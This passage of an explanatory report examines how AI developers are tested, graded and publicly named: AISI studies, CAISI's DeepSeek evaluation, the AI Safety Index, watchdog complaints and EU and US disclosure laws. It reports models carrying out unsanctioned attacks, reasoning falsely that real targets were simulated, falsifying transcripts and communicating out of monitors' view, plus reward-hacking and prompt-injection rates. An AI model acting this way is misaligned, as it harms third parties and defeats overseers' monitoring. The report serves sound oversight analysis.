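Both results could be correct. A model might obey restrictions more often across hundreds of ordinary tasks and still behave worse in one unusual situation. AISI's test was unusual because it gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task, as Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* explained. The 29.2% figure therefore describes Astra's behavior without its normal safeguards after an approach had already failed, not the probability that a customer's agent will attack someone.

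Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so if two models are equally inclined to attack, the more capable one will complete more attacks and look worse. AISI found that Astra engaged in more unsanctioned activity generally, which suggests that skill doesn't fully explain the increase. But the headline rates don't show how much of it came from a greater willingness to break the rules.

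Astra also often asked permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval even when it had worked out that the reply was probably automatic. The reply was arguably ambiguous, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to list exactly which parts of the environment it could target.

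AISI thought the study's main weakness was that Astra may have realised it was in a simulation. A model might be more willing to attack if it thinks nobody can get hurt, or behave better than usual if it suspects a safety test. AISI thought Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, but did not claim to know how often.

### Did Mythos 5 know that its targets were real?

The July incident had raised the same doubt, because AISI could not tell whether the agents had understood that they were dealing with real people. In October, AISI published another study of Mythos 5, which The Indian Express described in detail. The researchers gave the model a standard summary of its work so far. They then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead with the attack would be harmful.

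When they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, Mythos 5 attacked just as often. Sometimes it agreed that the attack would be harmful and continued anyway. At other times it wrongly decided that the target was simulated. It never mistook a simulated target for a real one.

AISI called this "motivated reasoning" because the errors always favoured continuing the task. If Mythos 5 had simply been confused, some of its mistakes should have gone the other way. This weakens the most charitable explanation of the July incident, that the agent honestly believed it was in a game. AISI also observed similar unsanctioned behaviour from GPT-6 Astra in several comparable scenarios, so the concern is not limited to Anthropic.

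AISI tested the model only on cybersecurity tasks and could not determine why it reasoned this way. AISI said finding the cause would require more experiments and more information about the training, which Anthropic holds.

Anthropic had already reported "biased reasoning" in its own review of three incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems, and in that review it promised to assess AISI's transcripts separately. In the later assessment, Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but acknowledged that one of its AI-powered monitors would probably have missed it, because the model's invalid reasoning made the actions seem justified.

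Those statements are compatible if Anthropic has several monitors and another would have caught the behaviour, which AISI's study did not test. The study's finding is about the model. The weakness in the monitor, which concerns Anthropic's practices, became known because the company admitted it.

### Chinese models and national rivalry

The American institute, CAISI, carried out its best-known evaluation of named models in September 2025, comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. When testers used a common technique for getting round refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely, on average, to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

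CAISI announced that it found "shortcomings and risks" in DeepSeek's models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed that American AI "dominates".

Later comparisons were more restrained. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. AISI separately found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

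These findings are about ability but are easy to misread as findings about safety. A model that is worse at hacking is less dangerous in that respect, so "trails the leading American models" is mildly good news, and it sounds like criticism only to someone who sees AI as a race between countries.

Critics have good reason to suspect that rivalry influences whom CAISI names. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. CAISI then reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as the American models did. A government can choose a test like this because it expects a rival to fail. The numbers may be accurate, but the comparison would be fairer with a similar test of how often American models repeat misleading claims from Washington.

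The tests of malicious requests and planted instructions are harder to dismiss. CAISI also ran them on the American models, and a model that complies endangers its users wherever it comes from. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so sceptical researchers in another country can repeat the tests. The gap between 94% and 8% is too large for small differences in method to explain, although the developer's own service may add filters that a downloaded copy lacks.

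Institutes may also criticize downloadable models more because they can test them without asking the developer and don't risk losing access by publishing a harsh result. The leading American models are mostly closed, so testers need the developer's help to examine them with the safeguards off. An institute with no national bias might therefore still be blunter about DeepSeek than about OpenAI.

All of AISI's 2026 findings about cheating and unsanctioned attacks named American models, which is evidence against the charge that Western institutes criticise only Chinese companies. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and AISI also published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. These examples don't rule out bias in CAISI's choice of subjects, since AISI is British and under no instruction from Washington to examine Chinese models.

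### How voluntary access limits candour

AISI's dependence on developers affects both what it can learn and what it may be willing to publish. For example, its learning was limited by not having access to the full reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. AISI mentioned this in its cheating study but had no power to obtain full access.

The second problem is harder to observe, because a result that AISI decides not to publish leaves no public trace. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's December 2025 announcement of AISI's first broad report on AI trends, offers a hint. It stated that protection against misuse "still varies across companies", but the summary of findings did not identify which companies had weaker protection. The announcement also praised "huge strides" and said that AISI was working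 constructively with the companies.

AISI may have left out the names to avoid directing criminals to the model with the weakest safeguards, or to give its developer time to fix the problem. But the names would have helped customers choosing between models.

Voluntary access did not stop AISI from publishing findings in 2026 that embarrassed its partners. It named Mythos 5 as the source of almost all the unsanctioned actions in July and published the Astra rates within weeks of that model's release. However, its specific criticism was of models and its own testing. AISI discussed developers' practices in a post of 12 October, but summarised the subject as the challenges facing "frontier AI organisations" as a group.

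Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September 2026 (*AI safety and ARIA governance*). She asked whether voluntary commitments from developers were still sufficient after the attack on Hugging Face, or whether the government was considering legal requirements. Events that month showed how easily AISI could lose access for reasons outside its control.

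### The models AISI did not receive

Anthropic did not give AISI its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which it described as available only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

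AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the missing model in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Two days earlier Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time that month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

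The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for "every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

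There is little evidence that the request was punishment for AISI's harsh findings. AISI published its results on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, four days after the news broke. The August incident report came before the news, but it also named an OpenAI model, and OpenAI later let AISI test Astra before release. Earlier in the year, the US government had already blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

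Politics as well as security may have motivated the request. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was at the United Nations that week to promote AISI as a leader in global AI regulation, an idea Trump dismissed as a "globalist scheme". Nobody has published evidence that this prompted the request, but it would be a more plausible political motive than annoyance at a test result.

In October the White House reversed the restriction after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, also summarising The Telegraph's report, wrote on 12 October that AISI would receive models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI before release. By December AISI was publishing results from tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled.

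## How do independent ratings and watchdogs judge developers?

Non-profits, academics and campaign groups try to judge how developers run their businesses, which government testers mostly avoid doing in public. They rely on what companies publish or choose to disclose in surveys, and on what journalists uncover.

Some independent groups score companies' practices against a list of indicators. Others compare what a company did with what it said it would do. A few run model trackers, which apply the same tests to many companies' models. The first two methods assess a company's practices, while trackers measure how its models behave, so a company can do well on one and badly on another.

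### Grading practices

The best-known rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The July 2026 edition graded nine developers on 37 indicators, such as whether outside experts test a model before release. The indicators cover six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Existential safety means preparing to keep control of future AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

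The institute's staff collected evidence from system cards, research papers, test results, news reports and a survey of the companies. They gave it to seven outside reviewers, who graded companies in the areas they knew about. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each company in each area, then averaged the six area scores. An A+ is worth 4.3 points, a C+ 2.3 and an F zero.

| Developer | Score | Grade | Winter 2025 grade | Answered the survey |
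|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not rated | No |

OpenAI's fall from C+ to C looks worse than it is, because the company missed a C+ by only 0.02 points. If five reviewers grade an area and one lowers a company's mark from C+ to C, its overall score falls by 0.01, so two slightly harsher marks could account for the whole shortfall. The institute also gave OpenAI a C on the scorecard but a C+ in the text. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral, however, is far too large to come from a few marks.

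Changes over time are also hard to interpret because the assessment keeps changing. The first edition, in 2024, graded six companies, giving Anthropic a C and the others D+ or lower, according to *“Future of Life Institute” AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum. For the summer 2025 edition, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) listed seven companies. The winter 2025 edition covered eight companies and used 35 indicators. In 2026 the institute kept those 35 and added two, on serious incidents and on military use. The indicator on serious incidents may have contributed to xAI's drop to an F, since reviewers criticised the company over reported incidents involving its chatbot, Grok.

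Developers have consistently scored poorly on existential safety. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported low grades for it in the winter 2025 edition. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest grade, a D+, and six of the nine companies failed.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, five weeks before the main attack on Hugging Face began, so the grades don't reflect that incident. OpenAI led the risk assessment area because it ran a broad range of tests and used outside testers. But the institute criticised OpenAI for finishing some external testing only after its staff were widely using a model, and advised it to assess the risks of internal use earlier. This criticism concerned a practice and pointed to the right general area, although the Hugging Face attack came from a test rather than everyday internal use.

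An overall grade can also hide which kind of claim a reviewer is making. The "current harms" area combines scores on standard tests, reported incidents, privacy practices and accusations from undecided lawsuits. A low grade there could mean that a model did badly in tests or that someone has sued the company. eWeek cautioned in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

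### How should a rating treat silence?

The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey took the top five places in its ranking. Companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer questions about it. But answering also gives reviewers more good practice to reward, so the ranking may partly measure disclosure. The institute admits it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are true, because it can't check them.

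A developer's rating can depend heavily on how the evaluator treats missing disclosures. Suppose a rating covers five areas, each marked out of 100. Company X scores 80 in three areas and discloses nothing about the other two, while Company Y discloses everything and scores 60 in all five.

| Scoring rule | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as zero | 48 | 60 |
| The rater drops undisclosed areas | 80 | 60 |
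| Silence counts as zero, but the three areas X disclosed count double | 60 | 60 |

The same evidence can therefore put Company X behind, ahead or level.

Suppose Company X averages 80 out of 100 in the three areas where it discloses its practices, and discloses nothing in two others. Leaving the two missing areas out of the average rewards a company for hiding its worst practices. Counting them as zero removes that incentive, but it treats missing evidence as evidence of failure. Each undisclosed area could deserve anything from 0 to 100, so Company X's true average is somewhere between 48 and 88. A rater could avoid most of the confusion by reporting the score of 80 alongside the number of areas in which the company disclosed nothing.

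The Future of Life Institute lets its reviewers decide how to grade a company that doesn't disclose information. The reviewers disagreed about the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. All three received an F for governance.

### Who chooses the weights and the reviewers?

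The six areas of the index count equally, although one has ten indicators and others have only four. If the indicators within each area also counted equally, a company's record on serious incidents would make up about 1.9% of its overall grade (one-ninth of one-sixth). The three indicators on whistleblowing would make up 12.5%, almost seven times as much, though few people would say that whistleblowing rules matter that much more than a company's record on serious incidents.

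The institute lets reviewers give more weight to whatever they think matters most within an area, so an expert can give little weight to an indicator that isn't informative about a particular company. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed or whether one harsh reviewer lowered an average. It could publish the range of grades in each area without naming who gave them.

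Some of the indicators also reflect the Future of Life Institute's own interests. A company can earn credit for information sharing by answering the institute's survey, and more by endorsing a 2025 statement that calls for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The institute lists that statement among its projects, and in February 2026 it announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. A developer could have careful safety practices and still think a ban is bad policy.

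Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) raised a related concern about the panel. Several of its members are prominent researchers and advocates who worry about advanced AI. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, for example, was publicly warning about AI the same week. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation.

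The institute replies that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but concedes that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements. A shared viewpoint matters most for existential safety, where the grade depends on how likely a reviewer thinks a catastrophe is. It matters much less for facts anyone can check, such as whether a company has published a safety framework.

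Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It argued that its customers can add the safety controls they need, and that outsiders can examine its models independently. This is a reasonable objection to the indicator on whether a developer stops customers from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, since a developer has little control over a model once people download it. But Mistral also lost marks for having no safety framework, which a developer of open-weight models can still write.

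Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said the aim of the first edition of its AI Safety Index was "not to shame anybody", but the institute now says it wants to create reputational pressure.

### Checking promises

Checking whether a company kept its promises avoids some arguments about values because the company chose the standard itself. The rater only has to establish what the company promised and whether it delivered, though both can be hard to determine.

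Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, studied 16 companies that signed up to eight commitments from 2023. These included testing their models for dangers, protecting them from theft and reporting publicly on their limitations. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. On each indicator, a company scored 1 if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 if the researchers found no such evidence by the end of 2024.

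OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. Companies scored worst on the commitment to secure model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to copy it. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The 11 companies that received those zeros may still have protected their models. A company may have good reasons for not describing its defences in public, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Wang and colleagues also acknowledged that the security promise made little sense for signatories that mostly don't develop models. Apple had less time than the others because it signed in July 2024, five months before the cut-off.

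The researchers argued that scoring disclosure was still fair, because the companies had made their promises publicly and could raise their scores by publishing more. They also thought that most companies could disclose something without harming their security or business. This is a good argument for more transparency, but a zero still doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. A company's score is better read as the share of its promises that it had publicly shown it was keeping. Low scorers faced no penalty, since the commitments were voluntary and the White House had set up no system for monitoring them.

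In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking commitments Google had made at an AI summit in Seoul the previous year. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the letter. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 without a system card. It published a short one about three weeks later, and fuller test results at the end of April.

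Google had described the March version as experimental. It replied to the letter that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including AISI, had checked the model. Nobody disputed the dates, only whether an "experimental" model counts as a release and how soon a developer has to publish. The Seoul commitments set no deadline, so a definite breach is hard to prove. But the public could use the model for weeks before they could read about its safety tests, and the experimental label did not protect them. The letter's signatories could not penalise Google, which had already published the missing documents by the time they wrote.

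### When a broken promise may also be illegal

Checking whether developers keep their safety promises has greater consequences when the law makes those promises binding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. In February, the watchdog the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software.

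The dispute was over one passage in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) treated the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity, the first time the company had done so at a launch. The Midas Project said the framework required extra safeguards at this rating against a model that deceives its operators or sabotages safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

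OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure it.

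The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked this ability, since an older and less capable OpenAI model had already scored highest in the world on tests of independent work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

The Midas Project's point about timing is persuasive, because a company that explains its rules in the same document that announces a new model can choose the reading that lets it release the model. But the timing alone doesn't prove the legal accusation. A court would have to decide what the framework required and whether the model met the conditions. The Midas Project was working from public documents, so it could see that OpenAI had not described the safeguards, but it could not see everything the company had done internally.

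The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Fortune later changed the headline of Nolan's article to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim, and moved the company's denial higher up. Readers of the first version could more easily have mistaken a watchdog's allegation for an established violation.

The argument returned after the attack on Hugging Face, when Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts were questioning whether OpenAI had properly applied the same type of safeguard to models it used internally. By September the Midas Project was alleging at least three breaches of SB 53 that year, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*. Its newer complaint concerned a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in which OpenAI had promised in May to give each new model a risk level from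 one to three in each of four categories. The Midas Project could find no such levels for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI again denied breaking the law. It said it had assessed those models under its Preparedness Framework, which remained the basis of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements. The Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, one of the four categories. This complaint is easier to test than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because anyone can check whether a risk level is missing. However, OpenAI could have assigned the levels without publishing them.

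No public ruling has settled either accusation. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI may not settle them, since International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* listed no separate claim under SB 53 in the suit.

Checks on whether a company keeps its promises can also mislead, because the company can pass by promising less. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. To notice such changes, a watchdog needs to keep old versions of each company's framework.

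### Comparing models

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. The tracker runs 17 sets of tests on leading models, covering subjects ranging from help with biological weapons to political bias. iAfrica reported wide differences between the models.

One set of ratings measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to get a high score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, had a rate of 4.1%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 had a rate of 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%.

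There are only 25 scenarios, so a single scenario could account for the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. If each scenario counts equally, a model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others gets 4%. The results for xAI and Google are much harder to dismiss, because those models must have cheated across many scenarios.

Another set measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reported a 64.7% rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

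These figures depend on how many attempts the attacker gets, which here was 15. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 94.3% success rate over 15 attempts would mean about 17% per attempt. The 94.3% figure is the better guide for a company whose agent reads thousands of web pages a day.

Google made the models that best resisted prompt injection and one of the worst for reward hacking, so it would be misleading to call it either the safest or the most dangerous developer on this evidence. A result for one type of misbehaviour is also weak evidence about another. AISI had found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often carried out attacks nobody had asked for, and its successor's low rate of reward hacking doesn't show that OpenAI has fixed that problem.

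Gray Swan has ties to two of the companies it ranks. Zico Kolter, its co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired the board's safety committee. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the 17 sets of tests. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

The results give little sign that Nvidia was favoured, since its model did worst on prompt injection and its models were among the worst on reward hacking. The link with OpenAI is more awkward because an OpenAI model did best on reward hacking. This isn't evidence of bias, and Google's models beat OpenAI's on prompt injection. But a rater can favour a company unintentionally, for example by choosing scenarios that resemble the ones its staff already know.

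Gray Swan's Nick Winter said the field needs evidence people can verify and challenge. The best check on Gray Swan's independence would be for another group with no ties to OpenAI to write its own reward-hacking scenarios and see whether the ranking holds. Repeating Gray Swan's tests would catch errors in how it ran them, but not bias in its choice of scenarios.

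## Which laws let a regulator publish a developer's name?

Gray Swan and the Future of Life Institute can name a developer whenever they are prepared to defend what they say, but a public authority also has to consider the law it works under. The European Union's AI Act and three American state laws on advanced AI contain many provisions on what officials must keep confidential and very few on when they may name a company. None of the four requires an authority to tell the public which developer was responsible for an incident.

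| Law | What triggers action | Who decides | When the name becomes public | What stays confidential | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A suspected breach, a serious risk, or a refusal to give information or access | European Commission | When the Commission chooses | Business secrets and the Commission's internal papers | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
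| California SB 53 | A missing report or document, a false statement, or a breach of the developer's own safety framework | Attorney general, then a court | When the attorney general sues | Reports of incidents, of risks from internal use and from staff | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Attorney general, then a court | When the attorney general sues | Reports of incidents and of risks from internal use | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
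| Illinois SB 315 | A breach of similar duties, or of the duty to have an audit | Attorney general, then a court | When the attorney general sues | Summaries of risks from internal use; identities in the state's annual report | $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Misuse of AI that harms people's rights | National government | The Act doesn't specify | The Act has no special rule | None |
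| China's rules on apps | Unlawful collection of personal data, among other breaches | Several national agencies | When an agency publishes its list, often after a missed deadline | Varies by agency | Removal from app stores, and fines of up to ¥50 million or 5% of turnover for serious privacy breaches |

### The EU: from an expert's alert to a fine

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many kinds of tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them through its AI Office.

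Under Article 90 of the Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert sets out the facts and the panel's reasons and identifies a contact at the model's developer, so it names the developer, but only to officials. The Commission informs a board of national representatives and decides whether to act. It can also act without an alert, for example after a complaint from a business that builds products on the model.

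The Commission would probably start by asking Company X for documents under Article 91. If the answers are inadequate, or if it wants to investigate a serious risk directly, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed procedure, allows it to demand the model's weights, its source code and as much access as the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the testers do. It can appoint outside experts after checking whether they have had contracts with the developer over at least the previous 12 months.

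The Commission's powers go far beyond those of the UK's AI Security Institute, which relies on developers to grant access voluntarily. The Commission can fine a developer just for refusing access.

If the evaluation raises serious concerns, Article 93 lets the Commission tell Company X to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. Article 94 gives developers the same procedural rights as companies in EU product-safety cases, including written reasons for a decision and, except in urgent cases, a chance to respond beforehand.

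The last stage is a fine. According to *Article 101*, the European Commission's annotated copy of the provision, the Commission must first find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

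Before fining a developer, the Commission has to send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus supporting documents. The developer can ask for more time, but the Commission doesn't have to consider anything that arrives late.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an initial look at the evidence suggests a breach, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. Such an order could do more commercial harm than a fine, although the Commission would not yet have established that the developer did anything wrong.

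### When would the Commission name a developer?

Article 101 and the implementing regulation neither require the Commission to announce an investigation or publish a fine nor forbid it from doing so. Article 78 of the Act protects confidential information that officials obtain, such as trade secrets and source code, but the name of a company under investigation is rarely a trade secret.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, requires the Commission to publish its main enforcement decisions with the names of the parties. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for developers of general-purpose models. However, the implementing regulation lets the Commission ask companies to mark the business secrets in a decision, which suggests that the Commission expects outsiders to read the rest.

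The Commission could therefore name Company X when it opens proceedings, when it issues a fine, or never. The company would find an early announcement hard to answer, because under the regulation it can't see the Commission's file until it receives the preliminary findings. Even then, the company itself receives only redacted documents. A few outside lawyers and experts can usually read the full versions but must keep them confidential. Company X can use what it learns from the file only in the case and related court proceedings, so it couldn't respond to bad press by publishing an exculpatory document from the file.

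The Commission must issue a decision when it closes a case without a fine, but the regulation doesn't require it to publish that decision either. A developer that the Commission named at the start might therefore have to announce for itself that it was cleared. The Commission can reopen the case later, for instance if the developer gave it misleading information.

CCIA Europe's *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) called for stronger procedural fairness and rights of defence when the regulation was still a draft. CCIA Europe represents technology companies, which have an interest in making enforcement harder. But even a company that has broken the rules deserves a proper chance to answer, and a rule on the timing of announcements would place little burden on the Commission.

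The Commission has had the power to fine these developers since 2 August 2026, and the implementing regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the Act. It is too early to know how readily the Commission will name developers, or at what stage.

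The attack on Hugging Face peaked about three weeks before the Commission gained the power to fine developers. The regulation lets the Commission fine them for conduct up to five years old, but it doesn't specify whether this includes conduct from before August 2026.

### California: anonymous incidents and named defendants

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the law behind the Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, though most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

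The public can't obtain these reports under California's public records law. From January 2027 the office must produce an annual report on the incidents, with the information combined and anything that identifies a company removed. The same law also exempts staff complaints and developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

The annual report may not do much to conceal which developer had an incident. Suppose only six companies are large enough for the law to apply fully, and the office reports one incident. If four of them have said publicly that they had nothing to report, readers will suspect both of the others, though only one had an incident.

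SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. It covers four situations:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
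- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The attack on Hugging Face probably doesn't fit the first three, because nobody has reported an injury or damage on that scale. The fourth is arguable. OpenAI's agents communicated on an unapproved message board and falsified parts of some transcripts, which a regulator could call deception to avoid monitoring. A developer could reply that the agents were mainly trying to do well on a test and that the episode didn't make a catastrophe materially more likely. The attack might therefore not have required a report, although it was one of the most widely reported AI incidents of 2026.

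A qualifying incident isn't in itself a violation of SB 53. The law penalises a large developer for failing to report an incident, failing to publish a required document, misleading the public about catastrophic risk or breaking its own safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. A lawsuit can name a developer for hiding an incident, but a developer that reports on time can remain anonymous in the state's publications, even if its incident was more serious.

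That gives developers a good reason to report. It also means that the state publishes a developer's name under SB 53 only for an alleged breach of that law, not for causing an incident or for unsafe practices the law doesn't cover. California's attorney general used older laws on nuisance and unfair business to name OpenAI over Hugging Face.

Under SB 53, the public learns most about a named developer from what the developer itself publishes. Large developers have to publish a safety framework and explain any major change to it within 30 days. When they release a model, they also have to summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They can redact information to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but generally have to explain what kind of information they removed and why. These disclosures let the Midas Project compare OpenAI's promises with its system cards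 without help from the state.

### What New York and Illinois added

New York's governor signed the final version of the state legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies California's definition of an incident almost word for word. It sets a stricter deadline, giving developers 72 hours to report once they have good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Legislature, 2026) exempts these reports from freedom-of-information requests and calls for anonymised annual summaries from 2028.

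The RAISE Act requires large developers to register with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which publishes a list of those that have registered. Appearing on the list doesn't imply wrongdoing, but a large developer's absence could, since operating a model in New York without registering carries a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing.

The same office can also write new rules on publishing information, including after a critical safety incident. It might be able to use this power to make developers publish their own accounts of what went wrong. That would identify the developers involved in New York incidents, though their original reports to the state would stay confidential. California's law gives its Office of Emergency Services no comparable power.

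Illinois went further with SB 315, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first American law to make large AI developers hire independent auditors. The annual audits begin in January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer must publish a "high-level summary" on its website within 30 days of receiving the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

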